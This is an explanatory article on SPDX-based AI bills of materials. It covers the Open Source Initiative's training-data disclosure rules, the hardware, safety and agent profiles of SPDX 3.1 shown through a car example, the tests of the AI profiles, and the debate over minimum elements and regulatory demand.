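On 28 October 2024, the day before Stewart's talk in Tokyo, the Open Source Initiative published its first definition of open-source AI, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). To meet it, a developer must give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

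In the definition's text, the Open Source Initiative sets out what this involves. The developer must describe all the data, including any that it can't share, and explain where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how people labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any data that is public or available from someone else, and say where to get it. The Initiative's answers to questions divide data into four classes:

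| Class of data | Who can get it | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone, who may also change it and pass it on | The data |
| Public | Anyone, for as long as it stays available | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable | Anyone who meets the supplier's terms, which may include a fee | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Nobody outside, for example because it contains personal information | A detailed description |

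On open data, these answers go further than the definition's text, which requires the developer to say where to obtain public data but not to supply a copy.

The Open Source Initiative rejects the comparison between data and source code, yet it requires much more information about data than SPDX does. An AI BOM that marks Heron's training data as unknown can still conform to SPDX, but Heron would fail the Initiative's test even though anyone can download the model. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia and OLMo, two models from research organisations, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral were among those that failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. Developers who don't need the Initiative's label can ignore the definition.

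SPDX's Dataset profile could hold much of the information that the Initiative wants, so a developer who had already written a thorough AI BOM would have less work meeting the definition. The definition also gives developers a reason to fill in fields that SPDX leaves optional.

Some critics think a description of the training data is not enough. One of them, Zaitsev, argues in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is "flawed", experts say* that a model is not open source unless anyone can freely obtain its training data. A participant in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, argued that the information the original developers had was the data itself, so a description can't put anyone else in the same position.

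These critics take the source-code comparison more literally than Stewart does. If data is a model's source, an open-source developer should release it, and even a perfect AI BOM would not be enough. Stewart asks only for a record, which lets people trace a dataset already known to be faulty, but finding the fault requires the data itself.

The Initiative accepts descriptions because some useful data, such as medical records, can't legally be shared. It wants a hospital to be able to read the description and build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Similarly, Larkfield can't publish its customers' conversations, so Heron-Support could never be open source under the critics' rule. It could qualify under the Initiative's rule, but Larkfield would have to describe the conversations in detail and release its code and the model on suitable terms, and Heron's developer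 would have to disclose what data it had used.

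## From models to whole systems, and how the standard has fared (2025 to 2026)

By late 2025, Stewart was asking developers to record more than code and data. On 22 October she and O'Neall spoke at the PyTorch Conference, for people who build AI with the PyTorch software library. The SPDX AI Working Group says their talk covered "system level risk analysis" for licences, security and bias in training data. Stewart uses "system" to include the chips a product runs on and the online services it calls.

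She explained this more fully at FOSDEM in February 2026, in a talk on the first release candidate of SPDX 3.1, a near-final version for testing. Bennet had prepared the slides but was ill, so Stewart gave the talk. The emphasis on AI was largely Bennet's, but the main example, a modern car, came from a diagram that Stewart had been using and Bennet had adopted. Stewart answered the audience's questions herself.

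### What can go wrong in a car

Stewart asked the audience to think of the places where a modern car can go wrong. Software runs the dashboard and the entertainment. Sensors feed models trained to recognise particular conditions. The navigation sends the car's position to a remote map service, and anyone who tampered with that service could misdirect the driver. Self-driving features add a great deal of training data. The chips can also have flaws, which engineers sometimes have to work around in software.

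SPDX 3.0 can describe software, models and data. Version 3.1 adds profiles for hardware, services, supply chains, operations and functional safety. Functional safety is the discipline of showing that a system will not injure people when parts of it fail.

Suppose a carmaker learns that the K7 chip sometimes gets its arithmetic wrong, and that the chip's maker has released a software workaround. The carmaker needs to find every car that has a K7 but lacks the workaround. If it keeps hardware and software in separate lists, someone has to match them up. In a single knowledge graph, one query can follow the links from the chip to the cars and from the cars to their software. The graph may also show that the pedestrian-detection model runs on the K7. The workaround might slow the chip, so the carmaker would want to retest that model.

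Strauch and Carbno (2025), in *Capturing the Supply Chain as HBOMs, SBOMs and more with SPDX 3.1*, had already presented SPDX 3.1 as a way to keep hardware and software records together. Bennet's slides included a graph built from information Honda had published about its software. Stewart said that about 60% of what Honda had examined came from open source. The graph shows that SPDX can represent a carmaker's software, but it doesn't show that Honda uses SPDX to manage its cars.

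Stewart cares most about the safety part, because of her work on Zephyr and ELISA. When Linux receives a security fix, the maker of a safety-critical product has to decide whether its evidence of safety still holds for the changed code. She said people do this by hand, with "spreadsheets if you're lucky". The safety profile is meant to let software trace code to the evidence. The projects behind StrictDoc and BASIL, two tools for managing such evidence, are experimenting with SPDX as a way to exchange it.

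A larger graph also needs more companies to contribute. The carmaker can describe its own software, but it depends on the chip maker and the map company for the rest. The map company may change its service without telling anyone, so that part of the record can go out of date even when the car itself hasn't changed.

### Recording an AI agent

AI agents change even more often. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps by itself, such as searching a database or sending a payment. Suppose Larkfield lets DeskHelp issue refunds. Its behaviour now depends on its written instructions (the prompt) and the payment tool, as well as on Heron-Support. If an employee changes the refund limit in the prompt from €20 to €2,000, an AI BOM that lists only models and datasets will not change.

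Rajbahadur and colleagues plan to deal with this in SPDX 3.1. They describe new fields for an agent's identity and capabilities, and links between datasets, prompts and the material a model retrieves while it works. They also plan a way to record fine-tuning history, which could replace the loose "descendantOf" link between Heron-Support and Heron. At FOSDEM, Stewart still listed agents among the unfinished work.

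Even a finished version would have limits. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that an agent may start up for a single task, act with delegated authority, and disappear when it finishes. An AI BOM can show what a system consists of, but it can't fully capture what the system is doing at a given moment. Larkfield's AI BOM could show that the limit was €2,000 in March. To find out who received the money, Larkfield would need a log of the agent's actions.

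### "Are we trying to do too much?"

SPDX 3.1 also includes a list of standard names for more than 130 cryptographic algorithms. At FOSDEM, an audience member pointed out that CycloneDX, the other widely used SBOM standard, already had such a list from IBM, and asked how to make sure there was only one. With two lists, a company that searches for a weak algorithm under one name may miss products that list it under another. Stewart agreed that there should be one list. She said the owners of the other list could donate it to SPDX and work with her group, and that she had tried to arrange this. SPDX could equally adopt the CycloneDX list, and she did not explain why it should not.

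The same person then asked, "Are we trying to do too much?" SPDX 3.1 has fields for business information, such as a supplier's risk to the company, which Arm, Bosch and Deloitte had worked on adding. The questioner thought this took the project far from the technical community. Stewart replied that companies already have to manage such information and waste effort by keeping it in separate systems. The new fields are optional, and Stewart said, "We just want to make sure there's a language to make it happen."

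Optional fields protect a small company that wants to list only its software, but they help the developers of SPDX tools less, because those tools may receive a record that uses any of the profiles. The AI working group had already learned from its early drafts that people resist a standard that tries to describe everything. Stewart's answer would be stronger if SPDX were easy to learn, but she acknowledged complaints that the documentation "sucks", telling the audience, "I don't disagree." She promised more worked examples. A tool for exploring the graphs was not yet public because its developers were still dealing with internal issues at their company.

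She also asked for tools that capture metadata at the moment of creation, which extends her preference for build SBOMs to AI. Each time it runs, Larkfield's training script could record the exact version of the support conversations, their hash and the training settings, so nobody would have to remember them afterwards. The script couldn't report that the conversations are nearly all in English unless someone had programmed it to check, so fields such as knownBias would still need human input.

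### Still a release candidate

SPDX (2026) announced the release candidate on 26 January and warned that some features might change or disappear before the stable release. In September, SPDX's *Specifications* page still listed 3.0 as the current version.

Version 3.0 is meanwhile on its way to becoming an international standard. A 12-week ballot began on 16 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 5962*, a page from Serbia's standards institute. By June, ISO listed the voting as closed and the standard still under development. The draft, ISO (2026), contains the AI and Dataset profiles and would replace the 2021 edition, which describes SPDX 2.2.1 and has neither. This matters to organisations whose contracts require an ISO standard. The ballot does not cover the additions in 3.1, so a standard way to describe agents will take longer.

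### Four tests of the fields

Rajbahadur and colleagues, including Stewart, tested the AI and Dataset profiles in four ways.

| What they compared with SPDX 3.0 | Result | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| 14 items of information for registering or testing high-risk systems under the EU AI Act | SPDX can represent 13 | Suriyawongkul and Bennet, then Rajbahadur and Stewart |
| 46 requirements from eight studies | SPDX can represent all 46 | Co-authors Rashno and Rajbahadur, with feedback from two working groups |
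| Information that ten practitioners wanted | SPDX has fields for all of it except configuration and deployment | Authors of the paper |
| A company's ethics and legal checklists | An AI BOM could supply every item | A team at the company |

In the first test, SPDX lacked only a relationship showing who took part in testing a system. It can record those people's contact details but not their role. The same reviewers found that SPDX covered everything they looked for in US and EU rules on medical devices. They admit this was partly because the rules ask for summaries and descriptions, which fit into SPDX's general text fields. Such fields make the test easy to pass, but a program can't do much with their contents. The reviewers also reported more than 90% coverage of eight IEEE standards on ethical design, with gaps on children's data and on robots that nudge people's behaviour.

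The 46 requirements began with six uses for AI BOMs that a working group convened by CISA drew up in June 2025, including responding to security incidents and checking the risks of other companies' models. The uses were too general to test, so the researchers grouped them into three themes and looked for studies with concrete examples. Rashno extracted the requirements and matched them to fields, and Rajbahadur checked the results. One of the eight studies was Rajbahadur's own work on dataset licences. The researchers then showed the results to 12 people at a meeting of the CISA-convened group and four at a meeting of the SPDX group. Their response was broadly positive, but they said a line-by-line check would take more time.

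The interviews are better evidence that the group chose useful fields, because the interviewers did not show participants the proposed fields. Between 2022 and mid-2023, they asked ten practitioners from outside the working group 18 questions about how they traced AI systems and what an AI BOM should record. A lead data scientist wanted to know a model's licence, training data, biases and accuracy, and how its developers had tested it. But the sample was small, and the authors decided which answers matched which fields. The interviews also revealed a problem that better fields won't solve. An engineer at a startup said that "we usually deprioritise documentation" and that they then had to spend a lot of time explaining things to people.

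The company trial ran from June to September 2024 at a large multinational software company. Its security architects, data scientists and developers asked how much of their existing paperwork they could have completed from AI BOMs. AI BOMs could have supplied every item on the two checklists and 60% of the fields in the company's model cards. The team also tried to fill in AI BOMs for other companies' models by automatically collecting information from websites and services such as Hugging Face. This worked for 40% of the fields.

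That 40% saves someone from copying names and versions by hand, but a person still has to fill in more than half the fields or mark them as unknown. Copying a developer's claim from Hugging Face also doesn't verify it.

Together, the tests show that SPDX can hold most of the information that regulators and practitioners want. They don't show that suppliers will provide that information or that it will be true. Heron, for example, would pass a test of whether SPDX can record training data, because the "trainedOn" relationship exists, even though Larkfield has nothing to put there. A harder test would be to collect finished AI BOMs for models with public training data and count the errors and omissions.

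People who helped write the standard did most of the first test and checked the second, and people tend to read their own fields generously. The authors disclose who did each step, report the gaps, and say they do not claim that SPDX is the definitive answer.

### Too many lists and no agreed minimum

The SPDX AI Working Group lists 11 related efforts, including a British project called TAIBOM and another from the OWASP Foundation, which also runs CycloneDX. CycloneDX has its own machine learning extension, ML-BOM, which covers models and datasets. Rajbahadur and colleagues call CycloneDX a credible alternative but say ML-BOM misses some of the complexity of a model's life cycle. They are not neutral, since they contribute to SPDX, CycloneDX's main rival.

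Friedman and Leiserson think both formats have made significant progress, and they do not choose between them. They think the main problem is that nobody has agreed on the minimum an AI BOM must contain. As a result, a hospital can ask Larkfield for "an AI BOM" and receive almost anything.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have tried to settle this by publishing a shared vision in 2025 and a list of 48 "minimum elements" in 2026. But the agencies say the elements are not mandatory, so Friedman and Leiserson argue that the list can't serve as a minimum. They also object that some entries, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and that the agencies did not consult widely on the list.

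Their own starting list is shorter. For a dataset, it includes the name, version, location, licence, supplier and a hash or similar check. For a model, it includes much the same information plus the models it descends from. They class a dataset's original sources, country of origin and processing history as harder, because companies often don't know these things or can't describe them in a standard way. SPDX has fields for some of this harder information but requires neither a hash nor a link to a parent model. Larkfield's record could therefore conform to SPDX and still omit items on the memo's list.

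Friedman and Leiserson accept Petersson's point that many of the largest AI companies keep their training data secret. They would still keep the fields and make suppliers mark the gaps as "known unknowns". They hope that this, together with pressure from customers, will gradually make disclosure normal. Their rule would also require the "trainedOn" link, which SPDX lets developers leave out.

### Who will demand an AI BOM?

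Stewart expects regulation and safety to create the demand. Her main example at FOSDEM was the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital parts and requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM. According to the OpenChain Project, manufacturers have had to report security problems under the Act since 11 September 2026, and the Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Stewart's group has been matching the Act to SPDX fields clause by clause, and a volunteer is building a detailed example for manufacturers.

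Her expectation is reasonable for SBOMs, since a government order did more for them than years of persuasion. It is less reasonable for training data, because a manufacturer could list its software for the Cyber Resilience Act without naming a single dataset. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because for some systems it requires technical documentation on the training data and where it came from. But as Friedman and Leiserson note, it does not specifically require an AI BOM. A company could put the same information in an ordinary report, and would have reason to use SPDX only if it were more convenient.

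Friedman and Leiserson propose a way to create demand before anyone agrees on a minimum. Governments and large customers could require a supplier to know what is in its AI products, respond when someone discovers a new risk, and answer questions about particular components. There are precedents. The payment card industry's security standard requires an inventory of software components without prescribing a format, and US government contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three Chinese companies. For AI, Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company asking a supplier to certify that its training data meets privacy requirements.

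The proposal resembles Stewart's reply to Petersson and has the same weakness, which is that customers have to trust what the supplier tells them. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification would help, but they see internal records as a first step and want customers to receive AI BOMs eventually.

Stewart sees safety as a reason to act whatever the law requires. She told FOSDEM that traceability comes down, in some cases, to "not letting people get hurt". In the abstract for a keynote near Washington that July, Stewart (2026) called accurate metadata "key" to keeping modern systems safe and secure, and named AI models, datasets and services among the new routes for attack. She had also said, in Anchore's *The S in SBOM Is for System*, that "transparency is the path to minimizing risk". Someone still has to act on the information.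 If the carmaker records every K7 chip but never checks the record against new warnings, its drivers are no safer. Friedman made a similar point that November in *Software Transparency Is Changing*, an interview with Schleifer (2026), saying that knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

The car industry has started with software. On 7 October 2026 the Linux Foundation released a framework that gives carmakers and their suppliers a common way to create and share SBOMs, with rules on completeness and alignment with SPDX. The framework covers software components and their dependencies, which is much less than everything in Stewart's car.
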